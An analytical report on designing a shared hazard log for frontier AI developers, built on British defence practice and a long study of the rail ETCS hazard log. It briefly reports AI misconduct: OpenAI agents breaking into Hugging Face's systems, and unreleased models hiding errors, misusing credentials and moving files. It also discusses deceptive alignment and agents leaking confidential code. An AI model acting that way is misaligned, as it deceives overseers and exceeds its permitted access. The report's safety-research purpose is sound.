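# Designing a shared hazard log for developers of advanced AI

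## What a hazard log is and what AI developers share today

A hazard log is a continually updated record of what could go wrong with a system, who is doing what about it, and what evidence shows that those measures work. Engineers in defence and rail have long kept such logs, usually one for each project, such as a warship or a signalling system. Several organisations can also keep a single log together, known as a shared log, as some competing rail suppliers do.

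Companies developing the most advanced general-purpose AI, known as "frontier AI", face many of the same dangers and often investigate them alone. They exchange some safety information, and a few governments require them to report serious incidents. Whether a shared hazard log would add anything depends on what a hazard log is, and defining one requires some terms that safety engineers use more strictly than most people do.

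### The terms, with a boiler and a language model

Take a gas boiler in a house, and a large language model that can help a user make a chemical or biological weapon.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A gas boiler is a hazard because burning gas can give off carbon monoxide. An AI model can be one too, if it has picked up weapons-related knowledge from its training data. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety and law researchers at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that developers cannot completely eliminate this hazard by design, given the scale of the data.

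A *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm. For example, a boiler's flue blocks and fumes seep into a bedroom, or a user talks a model past its refusals and gets working instructions it was meant to withhold. *Harm* is the damage that may follow. The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Def Stan 00-056, 2023) counts death, physical or psychological injury, and damage to health as harm.

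*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A blocked flue is rare but can kill a family. Any one conversation with the model is very unlikely to help someone carry out an attack, but such an attack could kill far more people.

A *control* is any technical or procedural measure that makes a hazard less likely to cause harm or reduces the harm. The boiler's controls are a flue, a yearly service and an alarm. For the model, Feakins and colleagues start with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model towards refusing. Because this method is imperfect, they add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. For example, the alarm's battery could die in the week the flue blocks, or a harmful answer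 could get through despite both kinds of training. Controls can also create new problems. Training on human ratings tends to make models flatter their users, and someone at the developer has to accept or address that risk.

In British practice, residual risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (*ALARP*). Whoever is accountable for a risk must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. To take invented figures, suppose a £20 alarm lasts ten years and cuts a household's chance of a fatal poisoning from 2 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. Over its life the alarm prevents one ten-thousandth of a death, or one death for every £200,000 spent, so the owner should buy it. Rebuilding the flue for £5,000 might halve the remaining risk, but over the same ten years that would cost £100 million for each death prevented, so the owner may leave the flue as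 it is.

This balancing applies only to risks between two limits. The Ministry of Defence lets a project rely on current standards and good practice if a risk is broadly acceptable, but requires it to reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that British nuclear regulation sets these limits numerically, treating a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

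Nobody can yet give such figures for the weapons-capable model. Instead of estimating likelihood and severity, developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Another difficulty, according to Feakins and colleagues, is that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity looks infinite, and so does the risk. They propose ALARP as a solution because it allows deployment once the cost of further safety would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. It isn't clear that this helps, because a cost can be disproportionate only to a finite gain. Such a risk may also belong in the intolerable band, where cost can't justify accepting it.

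A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A boiler maker, for example, would argue that its boiler is safe in a house with a clear flue and a yearly service, and attach test results. Feakins and colleagues draw an example for an AI system in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram in which a top claim branches into supporting claims and ends in evidence. Their top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. This claim branches into two dangers, weapons capability and deceptive alignment (a model behaving well to hide other aims). Each danger then branches into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

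### What goes into the log

The Ministry of Defence's Def Stan 00-056 defines a hazard log as the "continually updated record of the hazards, accident sequences and accidents" for a system, along with information on how people manage the risk of each. An accident sequence is the path from a cause to an accident. With a boiler, for example, a bird's nest might block the flue, causing fumes to enter a bedroom and poison someone sleeping there.

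ASEMS Online's *Hazard Log* (2022), the ministry's guidance to its own projects, states explicitly that the log covers anything that could conceivably happen, including things no one has yet experienced. So the developer opens the entry for the weapons-capable model on the day someone there judges that the model might give useful help, even if there has been no attack or suspicious user.

Analysts then work out the accident sequences and rate the risk of each. They record the controls that the project has agreed on and give each control an owner. Under the guidance, no one below the person with overall authority owns the hazard itself, because one hazard usually needs several kinds of control. For example, a contractor might change the design, a training authority might change a course, and a user might follow a new procedure. At an AI developer, the training team might own the refusal training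 while a security team owns the checks on who holds an account. The analysts then look for links with older entries and record the evidence for each control as it arrives. Reports drawn from the log must distinguish controls that are already working from those still planned.

Past events also prompt updates to the log. An *incident* is an event that did harm, and a *near miss* is one that could have done harm but did not. (Def Stan 00-056 uses "incident" for the near miss and "accident" for the harmful event, which can confuse anyone who reads across the two fields.) After either one, the project team checks whether the hazard was in the log and, if it was, why its controls did not hold.

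### Four records that look similar

People confuse hazard logs with several other kinds of record, and AI developers already have access to all of them.

| Record | What it records | Who updates it | Does it track controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | The hazards of a system, the accidents they could lead to, the controls and the evidence | An administrator, using analyses and incident reports from the project | Yes, with an owner and a status for each |
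| Corporate risk register | Anything that could affect the organisation's objectives, lawsuits and lost sales included | Managers, at periodic reviews | Often, in summary |
| Incident database | Events that have happened | Editors, from voluntary reports and news | Rarely |
| Software vulnerability list | Known flaws in particular products | Researchers and vendors, through a numbering scheme | It may point to a fix, but not to who has installed it |
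| Risk taxonomy | Categories of possible harm | Its authors, when they publish a new version | No |

The corporate risk register is the closest equivalent to a hazard log. ISO 31000, the usual standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. A register limited to safety, with its scope, assumptions and past versions recorded as Ziosi and colleagues recommend, would serve some of the purposes of a hazard log. It would still need the accident sequences and the evidence that each control works.

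Incident databases, such as the well-known AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, have a different weakness. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such databases, many of which depend on voluntary reports, may over-represent the events that drew the most public attention, regardless of their probability or severity. A collection of past events also cannot include hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.

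The best-known vulnerability list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly known software flaw its own identifier, so that a bank and a software maker can be sure they mean the same flaw. A shared hazard log could well give each hazard an identifier too. But many hazards involve no flaw in the code. The weapons-capable model may be answering questions well, as its makers intended. Def Stan 00-056 covers such hazards by requiring contractors to consider the unwanted effects of a system's normal functions as well as its failures.

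Taxonomies of AI risk, such as the AI Risk Repository and the AI Risk Atlas, help a team notice risks it has overlooked. Other published lists cover controls. Neither kind of list records whether a given developer has done anything about a given danger.

### Safety cases without the hazard management

Several AI organisations have adopted the safety case from older industries. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them the subject of a research agenda in 2024. Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI field adopted the term but left out much of the method.

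AI researchers usually justify using safety cases by pointing out that nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use them. That justification holds only if AI developers also adopt those industries' techniques. The main one missing is hazard management through the whole life of a system, from design to retirement. Much of the AI literature concentrates on the moment of release. A framework by Clymer and colleagues, which later work has followed closely, assesses whether a model would do serious damage within a particular "deployment window". The resulting argument is essentially that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. An aircraft maker could not base a safety case on test flights that ended without a crash. It has to show that engineering decisions throughout development made a crash less likely, with tests such as simulated bird strikes as one step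 among many.

Feakins and colleagues also respond to Ryan Greenblatt, a critic within the AI safety community who thinks that safety cases harm clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk during development. Without that work, it becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

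This critique covers published papers, and it acknowledges that some of them briefly address earlier stages of development. A developer's internal practice may be better or worse than the literature suggests. Still, the point about method seems right. A release test reveals little about which control was supposed to prevent which accident, so it gives the developer little to consult when something fails a year later.

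Feakins and colleagues are more hopeful about hazard logs themselves. They describe the field as in some ways "already well-placed" to keep them, because developers test for dangerous capabilities, write openly about safety concerns and publish system cards, which describe a new model's risks and safeguards. These practices do provide raw material for a log, but a system card covers one model at one release, and its authors have no duty to return to a hazard six months later or to name the person responsible for each safeguard. Feakins and colleagues also have in mind a log inside one organisation, and they do not argue for the further step of sharing it between competitors.

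### What developers share in late 2026

Most of what AI developers now share is about events that have already happened. The main exception is a voluntary agreement from March 2025, under which six large developers exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the agreement.

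The Forum, an industry body, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, usually before anything has gone wrong. Reporting normally runs one way, from a company to an authority, after an event has crossed a defined threshold. A shared hazard log would be a form of information sharing, but members would have to do more than send each other messages. Each entry would stay open after they had received it, with a named owner for each control, until somebody showed that the controls worked.

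Incident reporting rules leave gaps in what developers must report and share. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, Californian officials said that the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The brief adds that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but that the EU's rules do not oblige developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. GovAI recommends that developers plan how to fix a failure and that someone then check that they made the change. A hazard log applies this planning and checking to each of its controls, before a failure as well as after one.

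Some companies have voluntarily gone further. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases in which unreleased models misbehaved during training or evaluation, including by hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online.

More sharing is planned or proposed, nearly all of it about incidents. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). In late October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international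 pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Three weeks later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's AI regulation.

None of these is a hazard log. A web search in December 2026 found no log that competing AI developers share, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, since companies could keep one confidential. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which announced a draft scheme for learning from AI security incidents, adds support by reporting that in August 2026 there was no broadly adopted framework even for sharing operational failures and identifying the controls that keep failing.

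### What a shared log could add, and why it might not

The case for a shared log among AI developers is inferred from other industries. The clearest benefit would be early warning. After the Hugging Face breach, every other developer that tests agents had good reason to ask whether agents could reach outside systems from its own test environments. A shared log entry on this hazard would prompt every member to ask the same question, and a developer could add the entry after a near miss or one engineer's worry, without waiting for a breach.

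Common names would help too. Feakins and colleagues observe that AI researchers say "threat model" for roughly what safety engineers call a hazardous event. Their own diagram then lists weapons capability as a hazardous event, although by the definition they adopt it looks more like a hazard, since a capability harms nobody until someone uses it. If specialists mix up these terms within one paper, five companies with five internal vocabularies will struggle to tell whether they have one problem or several.

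According to Ziosi and colleagues, there is severely limited evidence that AI controls work, because many are new and some have no sustained record in real use. Each developer sees only its own part of that evidence. By comparing log entries, members might discover that they all rely on refusal training against the weapons hazard and that nobody has tested anything else, which no company could learn from its own log.

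One objection to a shared log is that firms build different systems, so a safeguard that works on one company's model may fail on another's. The Def Stan definition ties a hazard log to a particular system, and a safety case holds only for a given use in a given environment. Developers could partly address this by describing hazards in general terms in the shared log and keeping confidential details and their own decisions to accept risk in local logs. But an entry with too much detail removed only names a category of hazard, so the shared log's usefulness depends heavily on how specific competitors are willing to be.

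The other objection is that a team with a ready-made list may check itself against the list and stop thinking. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from Koessler and Schuett, who studied risk assessment methods for AI, that taxonomies can give a "misleading sense of completeness". A shared log could make this worse, because every member might miss a hazard that the log leaves out. No evidence from AI settles either objection. The nearest thing to a test is the log that rival train-control suppliers have jointly kept since 2007.

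## How rail suppliers and defence projects share hazard records

That log covers the European Train Control System (ETCS). A computer on each train monitors the train's speed and distance, informs the driver, and brakes if the train is about to go too fast or too far. Trackside equipment sends the computer the speed and distance limits. Trains can cross borders without changing systems because the onboard and trackside equipment follow a common specification.

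By 2010, according to *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements* (2010), the European Train Control System (ETCS) ran on important lines in Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and countries as far away as China and Mexico were installing it. The trackside and on-board equipment often come from different vendors (*DEIS*, 2021), so a train fitted with one firm's equipment has to run safely on a line fitted with another's.

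The cover of UNISIG's *ETCS Hazard Log* (2022) lists seven competing suppliers: Alstom, AZD, CAF, Hitachi Rail STS, Mermec, Siemens and Thales. These firms write technical documents for ETCS together through UNISIG. They turned a working file into a formal document in December 2007, and issue 1.5.0, from May 2022, has 132 numbered entries over 279 pages. The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) makes it publicly available on its website.

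### How a hazard gets into the log

Most entries begin when engineers fitting ETCS to a particular line find a dangerous combination of circumstances and report it to UNISIG's working party on reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. To be entered, a hazard must be obscure enough that other railway projects might miss it, and its risk must be high enough to need a control.

Entry ETCS-H0019 illustrates what "unobvious" means. A train runs on a movement authority, which is permission to go as far as a given point, and on many lines a control centre sends it by radio. After a driver corrects the train's recorded length, the train's computer rejects any new authority until the control centre confirms the correction. If the control centre sends a shorter authority during that time, perhaps because something has blocked the line ahead, the computer acknowledges the message but discards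 its contents. The train then still has permission to run to the old, more distant point, even though the control centre has received an acknowledgement.

These tests make the log much narrower than the project logs that British defence guidance describes, which cover anything that could conceivably happen. UNISIG does not claim that its list is complete. Each project must still do its own exhaustive risk assessment, with the log as one input, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, even where an entry does not mention it. The suppliers also analyse the interfaces between ETCS components systematically in separate documents, which the log supplements. So a project that finds nothing relevant in the log has learned very little about whether its line is safe.

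Outsiders can't easily check how the working party decides that a risk is high enough, because the entries have no field for likelihood or severity. UNISIG also uses the word "hazard" loosely, and acknowledges that most of these items would count as causes of hazards under the rail standard EN 50129. The discarded message in H0019, for instance, could lead to a collision.

### One entry, field by field

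Every entry has the same six fields. In plain words, those of ETCS-H0001 read as follows.

| Field | Content of ETCS-H0001 |
|---|---|
| Hazard ID | ETCS-H0001 |
| Headline | A train may overrun the point that ETCS protects, if the train does not calculate its own release speed |
| Description | How the train can pass its stopping point before the emergency brake acts, and the four conditions that must coincide |
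| Proposed mitigation | Choose a release speed from which the train can stop in time, allow for a one-second delay in braking, and perhaps add a transponder near the stopping point |
| Mitigation allocated to | Trackside |
| Relevant in ETCS baseline | Yes, for all 13 compatible pairings of train and line versions |

ETCS gives a train a stopping point, where its movement authority ends, and often a danger point some way beyond it, which the train must not reach. Near the stopping point, ETCS permits a low "release speed" so that the driver can creep up to it, and the computer no longer monitors the danger point. The computer still applies the emergency brake if the train passes the stopping point. But because its distance measurement may be wrong, it brakes only when the front of the train must have passed that point even after allowing for the error.

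An accident can happen only if the railway is relying on ETCS to protect the danger point, the driver fails to stop, there is no transponder at the stopping point that orders the train to brake, and the brakes come on too late.

The train brakes too late if the measurement error, the distance it covers before the brake acts, and the braking distance add up to more than the distance between the stopping point and the danger point. Suppose that distance is 70 metres, the release speed is 30 km/h, and the brake takes one second to act and then slows the train by 0.7 metres per second every second. The train covers about 8 metres before the brake acts and needs about 50 more to stop. With a measurement error of 10 metres, it stops after 68 metres, just short of the danger point. With an error of 20 metres, it stops after 78 metres, about 8 metres past the danger point.

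UNISIG's advice addresses each part of this calculation. A transponder near the stopping point lets the train correct its position, which reduces the error. Engineers who leave out the one-second delay will be 8 metres out. Lowering the release speed helps most in this example, because at 20 km/h the same train, with the same 20-metre error, would stop after about 48 metres. In the entry, UNISIG concedes that the four conditions may coincide so rarely that the risk is low enough, but it still tells trackside engineers to do their utmost to avoid the hazard.

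The entry contains only advice. It does not name the person who must choose the release speed on a given line, and it has no place to record evidence that anyone has done so. Defence guidance recommends fields for both.

### Faults in the specification and hazards of integration

UNISIG sorts its entries into two categories by who can remove the problem. Category 1 contains shortcomings in the ETCS specification itself. Category 2 contains hazards that arise when a railway fits ETCS into the rest of its signalling, and the railway can control these with engineering or operating rules. H0001 belongs to Category 2.

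ETCS-H0125 is a simple specification fault involving the word "day". When builders are working on a line, its transponders may transmit information that trains should not use yet. ETCS can instruct a train to ignore them for a set number of days, but the specification did not make clear whether a day lasts 24 hours or ends at midnight. A train that stops ignoring the transponders too early might act on information from an unfinished line, and one that stops too late might miss a real instruction after the line has opened. As a stopgap, UNISIG advises railways to add a day to the period, and another to the time during which drivers must manually check for and cancel the instruction to ignore transponders.

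The lasting remedy is a change request, a formal proposal to correct the specification. ERA has managed changes to it since 2005. All 68 specification faults in issue 1.5.0 have at least one change request. Some requests cover several hazards, and hazard H0087 needed three. ERA's *Control Command and Signalling TSI* requires the agency to identify every error that might prevent the system from providing a normal service, and to publish solutions as early as possible. ERA's *Error Corrections of Current ETCS & GSM-R Baselines* describes how the agency assessed such errors with industry experts, which led to a formal opinion in 2020. The log links 27 of the 68 faults to that opinion.

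Such corrections can remove serious dangers. In ETCS-H0016, a train approaches an area under radio control and stores a movement authority to use once it crosses the boundary. The radio link fails, a signaller cancels the train's route and sets a different one, and the control centre cannot withdraw the stored authority. If the train then reconnects but receives no new authority before the boundary, the old one becomes valid, and the train may derail or collide with another. Change request 842 makes the train's computer delete stored authorities. In January 2011, UNISIG recorded the hazard as closed for the next version of the specification.

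A correction can also create a new hazard. The older specification did not explain how a train should recalculate its position when it passes from one transponder to the next, so suppliers devised their own methods. ETCS-H0018 records the risk that engineers may have designed a line around one supplier's method, which could make the line unsafe for a train with another supplier's equipment. Change request 782 imposed a common method, but where the line does not supply the distance between two transponders, that method ignores some of the error in the train's own measurement. ETCS-H0061 records the resulting risk that a train may be closer to a temporary speed restriction than its computer calculates.

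Integration hazards depend more on the particular line. In ETCS-H0003, a train in a yard reverses and changes track without passing a new transponder. It then reports its position relative to the last transponder it passed, but that position matches two places on different tracks. The control centre may locate the train on the wrong track and send it a movement authority meant for another route. The railway can position its transponders to prevent this ambiguity, which may be difficult at some sites, or it can make the control centre treat doubtful reports with caution, which slows operation.

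Hazard ETCS-H0022 can arise when one control centre hands a train over to another. Once the train's computer determines that the train has crossed the border, it accepts no orders from the old centre except an order to disconnect. If its report to the new centre is lost, the new centre has no record that it is now responsible. For a while, neither centre can withdraw the train's authority to move, even if the route ahead is no longer safe. Each centre may be working as designed, so a company that examines only its own equipment could easily miss the hazard.

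### Which versions each hazard affects

Correcting the specification does not change existing trains and lines, so several generations of ETCS are in use at the same time. Each major release of the specification is called a "baseline". Issue 1.5.0 covers Baseline 2 and two releases of Baseline 3, and every entry ends with a grid showing which combinations of train and line have the problem.

The grid has three columns for trains and five rows for lines. Lines built to Baseline 3 take up four of the rows because each release can send messages in either an old format, which Baseline 2 trains can read, or a new one, which they can't. Baseline 2 trains have the fault recorded in H0016 wherever they run, so a Baseline 3 line that admits them by using the old format has to deal with the hazard too. A line that uses only the new format can ignore it.

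UNISIG condenses these grids into one applicability table at the front of the log, with a row for each hazard, so that a project can find the entries that apply to its own line. The figures below are counts from that table. The last column covers the most recent configuration in the table, a line on the second release of Baseline 3 that uses the new message format.

| Status in issue 1.5.0 | Numbers | Still relevant to the most recent configuration |
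|---|---|---|
| Specification fault (Category 1) | 68 | 45 |
| Integration hazard (Category 2) | 26 | 25 |
| Left empty | 32 | n/a |
| Under analysis | 6 | n/a |
| Total | 132 | 70 |

So 94 of the 132 entries are live. About a third of the specification faults no longer affect the most recent configuration, mostly because later releases corrected them, although a few applied only to older lines. All but one of the integration hazards remain, as one would expect, since improving the specification does not move a railway's transponders.

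The table has since fallen behind the specification. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026) sets out three system versions under Baseline 4, which EU rules introduced in 2023, and the table has no column for any of them. There is no sign of a newer issue of the log. ERA's *CCS TSI Application Guide* lists the log without a version number, and the link to the latest version in ERA's *Important Information* (2024) leads to issue 1.5.0. UNISIG may well have a later, unpublished draft. For now, a project building to Baseline 4 has to work out for itself which of the 94 hazards it inherits.

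Baseline 4 could make the table simpler to maintain. The European Commission says all three versions now share one set of specifications, so engineers need to correct an error only once. Joint hazard analysis also continues for automated train operation (ATO), introduced in Baseline 4. In December 2025, after comments from external reviewers, the EU-funded project's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Europe's Rail, 2025) gained an annex that traces links between functions, requirements and hazards.

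### Who has to act

UNISIG never allocates a mitigation to the equipment on the train, because doing so would threaten interoperability. If one country's lines were safe only for trains with some extra function, trains without it could not run there, and Europe would return to national systems. UNISIG therefore assigns mitigations to whoever builds the trackside part, or to "external" parties such as the railway that writes the drivers' procedures.

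This is a sensible rule for keeping borders open, but it often makes someone responsible for a hazard they did not cause and can only weakly control. ETCS-H0055 concerns Baseline 2 trains that reverse further than they should. The computer brakes, the driver acknowledges and the brake releases. The specification does not clearly require the computer to brake again if the train keeps reversing, possibly into a route set for another train. Later versions correct this. For the older trains, the only mitigation in the log is that railways should have operating procedures to prevent the further movement, which the driver has to carry out.

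Sometimes the people who must act also lack the information they need. For the speed restriction in H0061, UNISIG suggests that trackside engineers add a safety margin to the distances they transmit. But it admits that they can't know how large a train's measurement error will be, and that a generous margin would affect every train on the line, however accurate its equipment. In ETCS-H0123, a train can in some circumstances release its emergency brake too soon. The trackside remedy depends on knowing the release speed, but on many trains the onboard computer calculates that speed, and trackside engineers can't predict the result.

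The mitigations can also interfere with one another. In two older entries, H0016 and H0021, the suppliers suggest timers that cancel a train's authority over a section of track after a certain period. In April 2022 they added ETCS-H0127, where they report that the specification contradicts itself on how trains should handle some of these timers. They note there that anyone who followed the older advice should also consider the new entry's mitigations. If the seven firms had kept separate logs, the firm that found the timer problem might not have known who else was relying on timers.

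The ETCS Hazard Log has no field for whether a particular line has the extra transponder or the new procedure. "Trackside" is a type of organisation, not a control owner. The Ministry of Defence's definition of a hazard log includes how people manage each risk, so the ETCS Hazard Log meets it only in part. It closely tracks corrections to the specification. For all other controls it works like a hazard library, and any tracking happens in each project's own records.

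### Review and record-keeping

The log's revision history shows in some detail how rivals agree on a text. The working party drafts an entry, and a more senior committee called the Super Group comments on it. Individual firms also propose changes. In early 2009, for example, UNISIG made corrections after comments from Thales and Siemens, and later rewrote part of H0029 along lines Thales had proposed. For several years the suppliers kept a working log alongside the version they exported to projects, and in 2013 they merged the two.

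ERA reviews the log, and its comments have had a considerable influence on it. A January 2017 revision addresses 27 numbered remarks from the agency. However, the log has limited official standing. The suppliers deleted a reference to it from UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023) in March 2009, while implementing ERA's comments, and ERA now lists the log as an informative specification, not a mandatory one.

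Agreeing on entries can take a long time. In October 2014 the suppliers removed eight entries from the draft, including H0055 on trains that carry on backwards, because they had not yet fully agreed them with ERA. They restored the entries in 2015, and the review cycle that began in 2014 did not finish until November 2016. Railways presumably want warnings that both the suppliers and the agency stand behind, but they can be exposed to a hazard while its wording is still being agreed. A "provisional" label would have allowed the eight entries to stay visible.

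Even with all this review, the revision history and the applicability table disagree in at least three places. The history lists H0130 among the hazards that the suppliers included in April 2022, but the table lists it as still under analysis, and the entry itself is blank. The table also lists H0095 as under analysis, although the history records its removal in September 2020. H0075 is potentially the most confusing. According to the history, the suppliers removed it shortly before issue 1.3.0, in February 2018, because they had not finalised it, and the history does not mention them restoring it. The table, however, lists it as a live integration hazard that affects every type of line. These mismatches need not have endangered a train, but they suggest that when people type a status into two places by hand, the two will eventually differ.

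UNISIG normally keeps a number in the list after emptying its entry, so that H0004, for example, cannot later refer to a different hazard. But the log contains no written rule against reusing numbers, and the suppliers have reused at least one. They deleted H0045 in April 2012 and gave the number to a new hazard that October. The first H0045 was an empty placeholder, so probably nobody was misled. If it had described a real hazard, an old safety document that cited H0045 would now point to the wrong one.

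A bigger weakness is the 32 empty entries. UNISIG leaves an entry empty either when the hazard is incomplete or when it is not relevant to any baseline, and a reader usually can't tell which reason applies. H0004 had some text in 2010 and now has only a line saying that projects need take no action. H0008 used to state that the hazard was not relevant to any baseline, but the suppliers deleted that explanation in March 2021. According to the history, they closed H0036 because a change request had been rejected, which could mean that there was never a fault or that the industry decided to accept one. An engineer who independently discovers one of these problems can't tell whether the suppliers have already considered it, or why they dropped it.

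The log shows that competitors can maintain a common record for well over a decade and publish it, including entries that expose flaws in equipment they sell. It is much weaker evidence that sharing prevents accidents. It does not record how many projects changed a design because of an entry, and nobody can observe how safe the same railways would have been without it.

### Libraries and tools in British rail and defence

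Other shared records are only meant as a starting point for a project. RSSB, the British rail safety body, has a generic hazard list and a library of "bowties". A bowtie is a diagram centred on a loss of control, such as a train passing a red signal. Lines lead from possible causes on the left to the centre, and from there to possible consequences on the right. The analyst marks on each line the controls that should interrupt it.

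A team can go through the generic list early on to check whether it has missed anything. Once it has chosen a hazard, it can compare its own design with the causes and controls already set out in a bowtie diagram. If the bowtie has a control that the design lacks, the team has to add it or explain why it isn't needed. But the diagram doesn't show how many railways have installed a control or whether it still works.

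Hales describes a database that holds the hazard analyses of earlier defence projects. A new team can learn more from it than from a generic list, because it shows how other engineers reasoned about a comparable system. Reusing that reasoning is risky, however, because it depended on the earlier system's design and how people used it. For example, an analysis of a fuel leak on a ship with a trained fire party aboard could badly mislead a team designing a ship without a crew. The team could notice such assumptions only if the database recorded them. An archived analysis also does not show whether its controls later worked.

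British defence projects also have a mandated tool for their hazard logs, Cassandra, and its later form eCassandra. With a common tool, new projects don't have to invent their own format, and engineers who move between projects don't have to learn a new one. But each project still has to identify its own hazards, and using the same tool does not make the logs shared, so two projects can record the same hazard without ever finding out about each other.

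AI developers could borrow from all of these. The published taxonomies of AI risk already cover much of what a generic hazard list would contain. Something closer to a bowtie library, with the usual causes and controls for each hazard, would take more effort to build but would reveal less about any one company than a live log. Developers would not learn from either that a control they rely on has just failed at a competitor.

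### How far the comparison with AI goes

In several ways, the ETCS log resembles what AI developers would need. Competing firms write it, and each project assesses its own risks and decides for itself what risk to accept. The entries describe hazards in enough detail to act on without exposing a company's designs. The best example is H0018, which concerns proprietary methods that differ between suppliers but explains the danger without naming a supplier or describing anyone's method. AI developers could write about differences between their safeguards in much the same way.

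The biggest difference is that ETCS suppliers build to one public specification and AI developers do not. Nearly three-quarters of the log's live entries are faults in that specification, and each can be handled by a change request to an agency that can correct the text for everybody. If refusal training fails against a new way of phrasing a request, AI developers have no common text to correct, so each has to test and retrain its own models. The closest AI equivalent of a Category 1 hazard is probably a flaw in an open protocol that several developers use to connect their models to outside tools.

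An applicability table would also be harder to fill in without common baselines. UNISIG can describe every combination of train and line in a grid of fifteen boxes. An AI entry would need to cover each developer's models, and probably each model's tools and permissions, since a hazard may appear only when a model can run code or reach the internet. Only the developers could supply that information, and they might consider some of it a trade secret.

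Rail suppliers also have a commercial reason to cooperate that AI developers mostly lack. A Siemens train may have to run on an Alstom line, so a misunderstanding between the two firms can stop both their products from working. Rival chatbots don't have to work together, but developers may gain a similar reason to cooperate as AI agents increasingly deal with one another and with other companies' systems. A gap like the one between two control centres in H0022 could easily arise in those interactions.

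Publishing a hazard log is also harder for AI than for rail, because people who want to misuse a model might well study a list of the ways its safeguards fail. Developers would need to restrict access to some entries, and the log would lose the outside scrutiny that a public document gets.

The rule about who must act also deserves some caution. Rail suppliers keep mitigations off the train for interoperability, which leaves the work to trackside engineers and drivers. AI developers would not have that reason to keep mitigations out of their own models, but they might still be tempted to leave the work to the businesses that use them. Those businesses usually know less about a model than its developer, just as trackside engineers can't see inside a rival's on-board computer.

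The two admission tests would transfer more easily, since neither depends on a common specification. They could still be awkward to apply, because a developer would have to guess what is obvious to competitors whose systems it has never seen.

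## Deciding which hazards to enter

It is hard to guess what a competitor will find obvious, partly because AI models have no fixed function. A train-control system has one job, set out in a specification, but a general-purpose model may mark homework, run a warehouse or write software for a hospital, and its developer often has no say in which. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) treats a model's use as the main determinant of its possible risks, so an assessor has to judge even a built-in fault within a particular use. A model that invents facts, for example, could ruin a lawyer by citing a court case that doesn't exist, but the same fault would hardly matter to a novelist.

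In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many applications, and therefore too many risks, to be assessed properly until someone defines the conditions in which it should work. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, whose makers write down the conditions in which a car should work, such as dry motorways in daylight.

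A shared log can't assume one domain for every member's models, so each entry has to state its setting. "The model invents facts" applies to almost any language model, so the entry should instead describe a situation that a developer can look for and correct, such as "A model that invents facts writes hospital discharge notes that nobody checks."

### One problem, described four ways

AI researchers and companies use the word "risk" for a dangerous capability, a behaviour, a missing safeguard and a harm. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its table of the "threat models" they covered includes a capability (persuasion), a possible behaviour (deceptive alignment) and a harm (illegal discrimination resulting from a model's outputs). In a hazard log with entries this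 mixed, it would be hard to tell which ones overlap.

Suppose an AI company uses an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) for its own research, and the agent can access confidential code. Four employees with the same worry might submit four different entries.

| Level | What the employee writes | Problem with using it as the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent can write programs that connect to the internet | The company wants this ability, so the entry would stay open for ever |
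| Behaviour | The agent sends confidential code to an outside server | It describes an event, so staff may wait for one before acting |
| Missing safeguard | Nobody checks what the agent sends out | It assumes the remedy, and the same gap may contribute to many hazards |
| Harm | A competitor obtains the company's code | A burglar could cause it without any AI |

A better entry describes a condition of the system in use: "An agent with access to confidential code can send data outside the company without anyone stopping it." Other developers can check whether this is true of their own agents, and can fix it without making the agents less capable. The four original descriptions still belong in the entry, as the capability the hazard depends on, the event to prevent, the control to build and the harm that could follow.

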